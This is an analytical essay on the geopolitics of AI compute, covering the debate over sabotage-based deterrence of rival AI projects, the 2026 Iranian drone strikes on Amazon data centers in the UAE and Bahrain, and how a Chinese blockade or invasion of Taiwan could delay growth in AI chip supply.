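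Finding out how far a rival has got is a separate problem. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to get inspectors in, but can't make that threat credible until it knows what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

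Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would solve the problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how narrow a solution would have to be, with security at AI companies strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere.

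### An AI project compared with a reactor

MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage would delay AI without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version of the model. Sabotage of hardware would rarely damage every machine. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of its potential targets, which were similar centrifuges at one site. AI chips are of several types and are spread across many buildings and companies.

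Osirak was a single building, so destroying it left Iraq without a reactor of that kind. An AI project's most valuable product is a set of model weights, which its owner can copy to another site before an attack. A copy stolen by a spy would also survive. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested counting such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would also leave two governments with a dangerous AI instead of one.

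The delay to AI from an attack on data centers depends mainly on whether the fabs keep working. In Gan's model, losing half of a company's chips and all new deliveries on the first day stretches an 18-month takeoff to about 45 months. If the company loses the same chips but new ones keep arriving on schedule, the takeoff lasts only about 19 months, because the lost chips soon become a small share of the total.

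The 19-month figure probably makes recovery look too easy. New chips need buildings and electricity, which an enemy could also attack, and an enemy at war would probably attack more than once. Still, the figure suggests that fabs are a better parallel to the Norwegian plant than data centers. Germany could not replace its one large source of heavy water, and only a few fabs make the most advanced AI chips.

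MIRI therefore proposes much earlier thresholds, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government could observe these far more easily than a change in research methods. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. An attack to enforce such a threshold would also be harder to present as self-defence, since ordinary businesses use the same chips and attacking a fab would look much like attacking a country's economy.

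Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about sabotage. The largest data centers give off so much heat that putting them underground would be difficult, and they think powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Protecting a project against such attacks would take time and money that its owner would rather spend on research. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival might choose less alarming methods or at least reveal hostile intentions by ignoring warnings.

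This claim is weaker than the name MAIM suggests, and it fits the exercises better. In the games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotage each other's projects, which slows AI progress in both countries but doesn't stop it. AI 2027 follows the same pattern: early cyberattacks fail, and later ones slow China down. But attacks can go further, as in one of the AI Futures Project's games, where missiles destroyed much of the world's compute.

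The target's response to an attack could matter more than the damage. Germany moved rocket production into a mine after the raid on Peenemünde, and Iraq hid its nuclear work after Osirak. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option for the United States, which could protect its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A rival that had been able to watch American companies would then face a secret programme with strong government support.

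### Would anyone carry out the threat?

China's leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was less dangerous than a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data center would carry an even greater risk of nuclear retaliation. Governments also currently regard AI training as normal business, but would consider bombing a company's computers an outrage.

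In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat in full. He argues that hitting hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland would require nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other's progress with growing suspicion, producing what Mazarr calls "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In 2025, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also questioned why a threatened state would give in, since stopping its own programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage.

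Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that ideas about acceptable behaviour can change quickly, noting that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. States would indeed be tempted to attack anyway, but Mazarr worries that an official doctrine would lead both armed forces to prepare for such attacks and encourage both governments to leave their projects exposed.

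One of their replies also conflicts with another part of the proposal. They say MAIM doesn't require a victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. But they also say early, limited attacks would signal to a rival that it had crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't send that signal, since the victim may blame the wrong country, a criminal gang or its own engineers.

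In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race because mutual threats would slow both countries down. But they warn that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which would leave states with only missile threats and make the situation dangerously unstable. A government that improved its computer security without protecting its buildings could therefore make a physical attack more likely.

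### The debate in 2026

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that depend on protecting AI projects. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while monitoring them closely. The United States would also keep up in AI research, and would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that an attack would be unlikely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller also call for a more resilient AI industry. Their plan aims to avoid disaster however fast AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

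The disagreement over MAIM is largely about how fast AI will change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one country can dominate. If so, nobody has much reason to strike, and protecting data centres is a sensible precaution. But if a few months of automated research can give one country an overwhelming lead, a rival may see that protection as preparation for seizing it. In late 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland expected automated research sooner than they had when Mazarr wrote. Progress could still be gradual after an earlier start, but there would be less time to build the defences.

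So far, neither government seems to be acting as MAIM's supporters predict. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see a long competition in which using AI matters as much as building the best model. In October, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. They urged the United States not to provoke a race, and to work on AI safety alone and with others.

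The most useful estimate comes from a sceptic. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviewed the debate in December 2025 and divided MAIM's prediction into three parts. Delaney gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, there was a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, there was a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give

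0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the resulting 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by the definitions given, the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also gives way. In the other 17 percent, China's attacks succeed but the United States decides to fight or keep racing.

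These are one person's judgements, but 42 percent is a high chance for an event that a scenario following the most likely path would leave out. Successful sabotage could also become more likely for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney notes that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centers would seem much less outlandish. Mueller likewise says that in such a war, either country might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or armed forces.

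## The 2026 Iran war: data centers under fire

The 2026 Iran war did lasting damage to cloud computing in the Gulf, but it has not visibly slowed AI development. In March, Iranian drones knocked out Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, and in September Amazon announced it could not recover some of its customers' data. Nobody appears to have been training a leading AI model at these sites, and the world's largest AI data centers kept growing throughout the war.

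### From the first strikes to November

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. By May 10 the UAE had shot down more than 2,200 drones, but others got through. On March 1, "objects" hit a data center in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and started a fire, and firefighters cut the power, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

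The next day a data center in Bahrain lost power. AWS then confirmed that drones had struck two of its buildings in the UAE and landed close to one in Bahrain. In messages preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out fires. It first expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", then at least a day. Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) that in April the damage spread to a second group of data centers in Bahrain and took the whole operation there offline.

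Iran's claim of a further attack in July is much less certain. The two sides reached a ceasefire in June, but by July 11 President Trump had declared it over, according to Reuters' *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026). On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed an attack by the next day, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The site had already been offline for months, so the outage there could not confirm the claim.

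Two weeks later, CNN treated the July attack as a fact. Its article, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), cites satellite images of extensive damage, but the damage could date from the spring. CNN also dates the first attack in Bahrain to April 30, eight weeks after AWS had reported damage there. It counts at least five data centers attacked by Iran and the United States, one of them in Iran, but this total is also uncertain because it includes the July attack.

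On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one part of its UAE operation. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027. The war has not ended. By August, two diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting, but neither had produced a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). On November 3, a senior Iranian official complained that Washington had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026).

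### Why Amazon could not restore the data

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one, but close enough to exchange data quickly. The UAE region has three zones. Bahrain also has three sites, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). In March the drones badly impaired two zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Another Bahraini zone failed in April, bringing the total to four of six.

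A rented server and its disk normally sit in a single zone, so they fail when the zone does. Customers can keep copies in other zones, and some AWS storage services do this automatically. When one zone fails, AWS sends requests to the others. In Bahrain, the damage to several zones was more than this system could withstand. MongoDB, which runs databases on Amazon's servers, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' databases in Bahrain were not working, and that nobody could change them, move them or restore them from backups.

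Backup zones work well against accidents because accidents in different places are mostly unrelated. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two zones fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Now suppose that there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack on the region, and that half of such attacks disable two zones. The chance of losing two zones is then 1 in 200, about 17 times as high. These numbers are only illustrative, but an enemy who chooses targets can defeat a system designed for bad luck.

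Storing data farther away protected it better than storing it in more zones. On March 3 AWS urged customers to copy their data to other regions, and later reported that most had re-established operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still read. Only data with no copy outside the damaged sites was permanently lost.

### Why Iran attacked them

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. They said the attack they claimed in July was also retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction.

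Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American policy made the data centers targets. The Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain had to give up Chinese technology to buy advanced American chips. The United States then used commercial cloud services in its war against Iran. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on Iran's list, which fits the argument.

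The evidence that the damaged buildings themselves ran military work is weaker. Responsible Statecraft points out that an AI model available through Amazon's cloud helped identify targets in Iran. But Amazon has data centers in many countries, so the model's use does not show that any of the military work ran in the UAE or Bahrain.

Iran may not have needed to know whether the data centers held military data. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy quoted by CNN, notes that a data center can hold both military and commercial data, and that nothing on the outside distinguishes the two. The sites were also attractive economic targets. Iran was attacking refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions to make the war expensive for America's partners, and a cheap drone could badly damage a building full of costly equipment. The military contracts gave Iran a justification for attacks it might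 have wanted to make anyway.

Neither motive had anything to do with slowing a rival's AI research. The war had outside causes, unlike the preventive attacks that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect, but Iran still hit data centers on the second day.

### The stalled plans in Abu Dhabi

The attacks threaten the Gulf's future in AI more than its existing computing power. In May 2025 the UAE announced plans for a data-center complex in Abu Dhabi that would need 5 gigawatts of electricity. The first large project there was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the opening date for the first 200 megawatts. In April 2026 Iran threatened to destroy the site.

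OpenAI was expected to lease a fifth of the complex, but the deal now appears stalled. By mid-September it had still not signed, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but a project of this size can also stall over price, chip exports or construction, so the unsigned lease alone doesn't prove that the drones were responsible.

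Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the research group's database of large data centers, listed the project in late November as under construction, with no working AI chips. It still projected that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Those dates are poor evidence that the war hasn't affected the project, because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025.

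Insurance premiums are rising sharply across the region, and some insurers won't cover certain risks. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were "thinking twice" about going ahead. The Gulf governments still have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, but a foreign company also has to consider whether it could protect its staff and machines there.

Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the UAE is considering underground data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja had already pointed out that heat is an obstacle to putting the largest AI sites underground. Power lines and cooling equipment on the surface would also remain exposed. Smaller underground sites may make sense for government records or banking, but they would do little to protect a 5-gigawatt complex.

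### Helium, gas and the chip factories

The war could also disrupt the factories that make AI chips. Chipmakers use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool silicon wafers, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war. Qatar was also a major supplier of liquefied natural gas to Taiwan, which generates much of its electricity from gas. Ships carrying either product from Qatar have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

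Attacks on ships in the strait had pushed up oil prices by July, and in November Iran and the United States were still arguing about reopening it. A long interruption to shipping could raise chipmakers' costs or force them to compete for helium from other countries, even though no missile landed near a fab. Factories can reduce the effect by recycling helium and drawing on stocks, and Taiwan can buy gas elsewhere at a higher price.

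AI companies were still adding computing power in the autumn, so any shortage had not cut off the supply of chips. This evidence is indirect, because chips take months to make and install, and a company that could pay more might get its chips while other customers went without. The full effect of a disruption in the second half of 2026 might not show up in data centers until 2027.

### How much AI did the war cost?

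The damaged regions, which opened in 2019 and 2022, provided general cloud services to customers such as banks. Epoch AI lists only one large AI site in the Gulf, the unfinished Stargate UAE, so it is very unlikely that any leading model was being trained at the sites Iran hit. But Epoch's list is incomplete, especially for sites under 100 megawatts, and the strikes may have interrupted smaller AI projects or the use of finished models.

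The growth of the largest AI data centers shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI reports that the most powerful one had computing power equivalent to about 490,000 Nvidia H100 chips on the day before the war (Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio) and 1,475,000 by late November (SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis). The record had tripled in nine months. At its usual rate of doubling every seven months, it would have grown 2.4-fold.

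That doesn't mean the war sped AI up. Epoch AI's power estimates are approximate, with about four in five falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Bombing a smaller site also can't lower a record, a weakness shared by Kurzweil's chart of computing. And companies had planned most of this year's growth before the war, so a fall in investment might not be visible yet.

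Comparing the Gulf projects with total capacity avoids some of these problems. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, mostly in the United States. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would add 1.3 percent to that total, and the full gigawatt would add 6.4 percent. If the total doubled every seven months, as the record does, the industry would add as much capacity as the first phase in about four days and as much as the whole project in less than three weeks.

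Even these figures probably overstate the loss. If OpenAI never moves into Abu Dhabi, the chips meant for the site there could go to another country. AI as a whole would lose computing power only if no other site had enough electricity and buildings for them. Losing the 5-gigawatt complex would be more serious, since it equals nearly a third of the capacity Epoch tracks today, but it would have taken years to build.

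Amazon also reported cloud revenue of $42.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the March strikes, and planned $220 billion of capital spending for the year.

By the test used for the scenarios, the strikes have not driven world AI progress, because AI would almost certainly be about where it is now without them. They may still change who shares in that progress, since the Gulf states had hoped to become a third centre of AI after the United States and China.

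The war had little effect on AI partly because of where it was fought. The five largest American sites have about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity, or 28 percent of the total that Epoch tracks. An enemy able to do to them what Iran did to Amazon in Bahrain could set back the leading companies much more than this war did, though it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

### Had anyone predicted it?

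Two of the fourteen scenarios contain attacks much like these. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Iranian drones hit a data center in the UAE. This is the closest match in location and weapon, but Iran's motive in the scenario is to stop runaway AI. The motive is closer in CFG's "Hot War", where China attacks data centers that American forces are using.

In both scenarios, the attacks play a larger role than they have in reality. None of the fourteen scenarios describes a war over something other than AI that wrecks data centers while AI elsewhere keeps advancing at the same pace.

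## Taiwan: what a blockade or invasion would do to the supply of AI chips

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off about nine-tenths of the world's supply of new AI chips. After the strikes in the Gulf, companies could still install their next chips elsewhere, but without Taiwan they would have few new chips to install anywhere. A blockade that left Taiwan's chip factories intact might delay the growth of compute by several months, while an invasion that destroyed them could delay it by well over a year.

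### What Taiwan makes

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips run from 62 to 97 percent, probably because they don't all cover the same chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives 62 percent for the capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, gives 90 percent for high-end chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said 97 percent, which Mickle calls slightly too high.

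For AI chips, the higher figures are closer to the truth. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process this year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. "3-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

An AI chip joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, in a step called advanced packaging. South Korean companies make most of the memory. TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, according to a New York Times story summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026).

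Packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than processors did in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processors are now scarce too, and The Decoder reports that TSMC won't be able to build enough 3-nanometre capacity for at least two more years. So the industry has almost nothing in reserve to replace lost supply from Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan would leave South Korea's memory plants running, but AI companies can do little with memory if they lack processors and packaging. A wider war could cut off the supply of memory too. Bloomberg Economics assumes that such a war would disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan, and estimates that it would shrink South Korea's economy by 23 percent in the first year.

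### What plants elsewhere could replace

TSMC's site in Arizona is the main alternative, but it is still small. Handel Jones, who runs a chip research firm, estimates that Arizona can make about 30,000 wafers a month on a 4-nanometre process, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, many on newer processes (SETN, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, 2026). Matching Taiwan's output would take eight to ten fabs of Arizona's present size.

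Chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so in a blockade the United States would have a small supply of processors that it couldn't finish.

TSMC is adding capacity in Arizona, but slowly. It was due to start moving equipment into its second fab there late this year and into the third in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The second should reach volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

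Part of the delay is commercial. Mickle found that chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more, and that for years few companies would promise to buy them.

Packaging may be quicker to replace than fabs. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for its main packaging method rose almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. But TSMC did this with experienced staff and nearby suppliers, which an emergency plant in another country might not have.

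Samsung, in South Korea, and Intel, in the United States, can also make advanced chips, but both have fallen behind TSMC. Engineers also have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before another manufacturer can make it. Japan's state-backed chipmaker, Rapidus, planned to start mass production in 2027, too late to help now.

According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, China's best large chip manufacturer, SMIC, works at 7 nanometres, and only 20 to 50 percent of the AI chips made for Huawei are usable. American export controls keep China from buying the machines it would need to do much better. By late 2026, therefore, the rest of the world could quickly replace perhaps a tenth of Taiwan's advanced processors and a smaller share of its packaging.

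### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

| Action | What stops | How soon | What could come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Whatever inspectors hold back, or all commercial shipping if owners judge the risk too high | Within days | Nearly everything, soon after inspections end |
| Blockade | Exports, then chip production | Exports at once; production within about nine weeks if no fuel arrives | Production, perhaps months after the blockade ends |
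| Invasion | Exports and production | At once or within days | Some production in other countries after years; Taiwan's fabs perhaps never |

In a quarantine, China would inspect ships and aircraft going to and from Taiwan and call it law enforcement. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war under international law, as the retired American admiral Scott Swift explains in *Report Launch* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Swift adds that China could accuse Taiwan of breaking Chinese laws on making or exporting chips. Inspectors could then hold back AI chips and let almost everything else through.

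A quarantine might also stop far more shipping than China intended. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes a 2028 crisis in which the Chinese coast guard boards and seizes several ships, and commercial traffic to Taiwan ceases. Taiwan would then start to run out of fuel, as it would in a blockade.

### The blockade wargames

That crisis is the starting point for 26 wargames, each covering 20 weeks. The designers gave China four levels of force: boarding ships, using submarines and mines, openly attacking ships at sea, and a wider war that includes strikes on Taiwan and on American forces. Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, ranging from Taiwan defending only the waters near its coast to American strikes on mainland China. The designers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let players escalate or try to de-escalate in the other five. For each week, models calculated which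 merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could produce with their cargo.

In a CSIS war game of a Chinese blockade, electricity was Taiwan's weakest point. Natural gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. If no shipments get through, electricity falls to 20 percent of normal by week nine, according to CSIS, which is only enough for emergency services. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chip production, stops at that level. The fabs might close much sooner, since a government short of power has little reason to give it to factories that can't export.

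In the wargames, Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard if the Chinese navy stayed out, but it could not defeat the navy. Without American help, mines and submarines destroyed 40 percent of the ships trying to reach the island. American convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most games, often with heavy losses. In one game, electricity fell to 35 percent of normal and recovered within the game's 20 weeks, after more than a hundred merchant ships and dozens of warships had been lost. In the worst game that Defense News describes, China also attacked the power grid, and Taiwan could meet only 24 percent of electricity demand.

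The five free-play games are the most worrying because they show how a blockade can turn into the kind of war that destroys fabs. Players were reluctant to escalate, but they matched each other's small escalations. The two navies fired on each other in all five games, and two games ended with missiles hitting mainland China, Guam and Japan.

These results are better evidence about electricity than about AI. The games didn't model how a fab shuts down or how many AI chips its customers have in stock. They also left out nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist. Because the designers chose the level of force in most games, the share of games that went badly is not the chance that a real blockade would go badly.

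Estimates differ on how long customers could manage without Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks to run out within weeks. A confidential 2022 industry study described by Mickle found that many of the largest American technology companies could carry on for several months. AI companies probably have smaller stocks than phone makers, because they have been short of chips for years and install new ones quickly.

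If the fabs survived, recovery could begin as soon as the blockade ended, but fabs that had stood idle without supplies might need months to resume exports. Bloomberg Economics thinks a total blockade is unlikely, while the Metaculus forecasters quoted earlier thought it fairly likely by the 2030s.

### An invasion, and what it would cost

A blockade or invasion could stop the fabs even if China did not target them. According to Bloomberg Economics, missiles aimed at military targets might hit them, cyberattacks or cut cables could leave them without power, and engineers might not come to work during a siege. Most of the chip industry is in and around Hsinchu, beside the beaches best suited to a landing. Mickle notes that after the Second World War the Taiwanese government discouraged factories there for that reason.

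Defeating the invasion might not preserve the supply of chips. In 24 earlier war games, reported in CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan usually won, but the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. Sanctions and the departure of skilled staff would make it hard for China to run any fabs it captured intact, according to Najafi, a researcher at the Institute for Economics and Peace.

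| Estimated fall in output, first year | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China (Bloomberg Economics) | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Year-long blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (2022 industry study) | – | 11% | 16% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It calculates the losses from a full year of each crisis to make them comparable, although it expects a blockade to end much sooner and thinks the fighting might last only a few months. But it also warns that a collapse in AI investment could increase American losses. Such a collapse would leave AI companies short of money as well as chips.

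*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of how long it would take to replace TSMC. One is a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up. The other, from a discussion, is that world production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months seems too short for anyone starting with an empty site, because TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and opened it in late 2024, in peacetime and with its own engineers. A competitor improving an existing fab could be faster. Fifteen years looks too long, since Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab already make far better chips than anyone did in the early 2000s. Several years is a reasonable guess for replacing Taiwan's volume.

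### How far back would it set compute?

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, and this stock grows 2.25-fold a year. A war then removes 80 percent of new supply for 20 months but leaves existing chips intact. The growth rate comes from *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that uses AI 2027's numbers to examine an invasion. The post applies the rate to yearly production, but in steady growth the stock grows at the same rate.

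Without the war, the stock after 20 months would be

100 × 2.25^(20/12) ≈ 386

so 286 units would be new. In the war only a fifth of those arrive, and the stock is

100 + 0.2 × 286 ≈ 157

In peacetime the world would have reached 157 in under seven months. It is therefore about 13 months behind when supply resumes.

What happens next depends on the fabs. If production returns to its old trend, the world makes as many chips each month as it would have without the war. It never makes up the 229 units it missed, but they become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. Two years later the stock is about 1,727 instead of 1,956, a delay of only two months.

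If production restarts from its pre-war level instead, the stock grows again as it would have from the day the war began:

157 + 100 × (2.25² − 1) ≈ 563

That leaves the world 18 months behind after two years, and the delay keeps creeping up towards the full 20 months.

Compute is now growing faster than this, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. A 90 percent loss also fits Arizona's share better than an 80 percent loss does, and the loss would be larger still if nobody could package Arizona's chips. The table's last row represents a 20-week blockade followed by about three months of restarting the fabs.

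| Growth per year | New supply lost | Length of loss | Delay when supply resumes | Two years later, if production is back on trend | Two years later, if it restarted from the pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 80% | 20 months | 13 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| 3.3-fold | 90% | 20 months | 15 months | Under 1 month | 19 months |
| 3.3-fold | 90% | 8 months | 7 months | Under 1 month | 8 months |

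A full return to trend after an invasion is hard to believe. At the current growth rate, the world's fabs would have to produce more than seven times as much as they did 20 months earlier, despite having lost the largest group of them. Even returning to the pre-war level might take more than 20 months. After a blockade, the outcome would probably lie between the last two columns, because companies could keep building plants in other countries while it lasted.

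### Why AI would fall less far behind than compute

The leading AI companies could take over chips that others are using. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably now goes to others. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the president transfers compute to OpenBrain, which multiplies the company's share by 2.5. That equals about nine months of growth at the current rate. But a government can do this only once, and Epoch AI thinks the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less to take over.

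Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. EA Crux Project cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Combined with growth in compute, this raises AI's effective computing power about 9.3-fold a year. In the 20-month case with current data, the war leaves the world with 163 units instead of 731, or 4.5 times less. Effective computing power normally grows that much in eight months, so the delay is eight months instead of 15.

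Eight months is probably too hopeful, because researchers with fewer chips could test fewer new algorithms.

### Who would gain, the United States or China?

The argument that China would gain starts with the claim that it has little to lose. Export controls already keep most of Taiwan's best AI chips out of China, while American companies depend on them. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent, while Chinese industry is short of only 30 percent of its chips. China could also keep making chips at home unless its fabs were bombed.

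*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches a similar conclusion. In one version of its model, China steals an American model and invades in March 2026, and the American lead shrinks to three months. If the invasion comes in November 2026 instead, the lead is eight months. Both dates have passed without an invasion, and the model understates how much a war would slow China's compute growth. In the model, the war cuts deliveries to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, while Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

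The argument for the United States rests on the chips it already has. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China gets much of its compute from Taiwan, directly or through smugglers, and that a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona plants and Intel. In AI 2027, American companies have seven times as much compute as China by August 2027. Even if American compute then stopped growing, China would need over a year to catch up at the fivefold yearly growth that the forum post assumes, and nearly three years if its compute only doubled each year. China's economy would also suffer more than the American economy, according to every estimate in the table of losses.

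The United States would probably keep its lead over China for the first year or two of a blockade or invasion, which is long enough to matter if a takeoff is close. After that, the advantage would go to whichever country built fabs faster. China has more experience making AI chips without Taiwan, but the United States has better chipmaking machines and TSMC's staff in Arizona.

A settlement could prove either prediction wrong. China might use a blockade, or the capture of some outlying islands, to demand better access to Taiwan's chips or to chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

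### Does AI protect Taiwan or endanger it?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it, because a war would hurt China's economy too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that AI is weakening the shield. Export controls have cut China off from the best chips, so it has less to lose from a war, while the American lead in AI depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders feared that this lead was about to become permanent, they could stop it from growing and take Taiwan at the same time.

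They might also feel a need to hurry, because an attack would slow American AI less with each fab and packaging plant that opens in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so an attack would slow American AI most before then.

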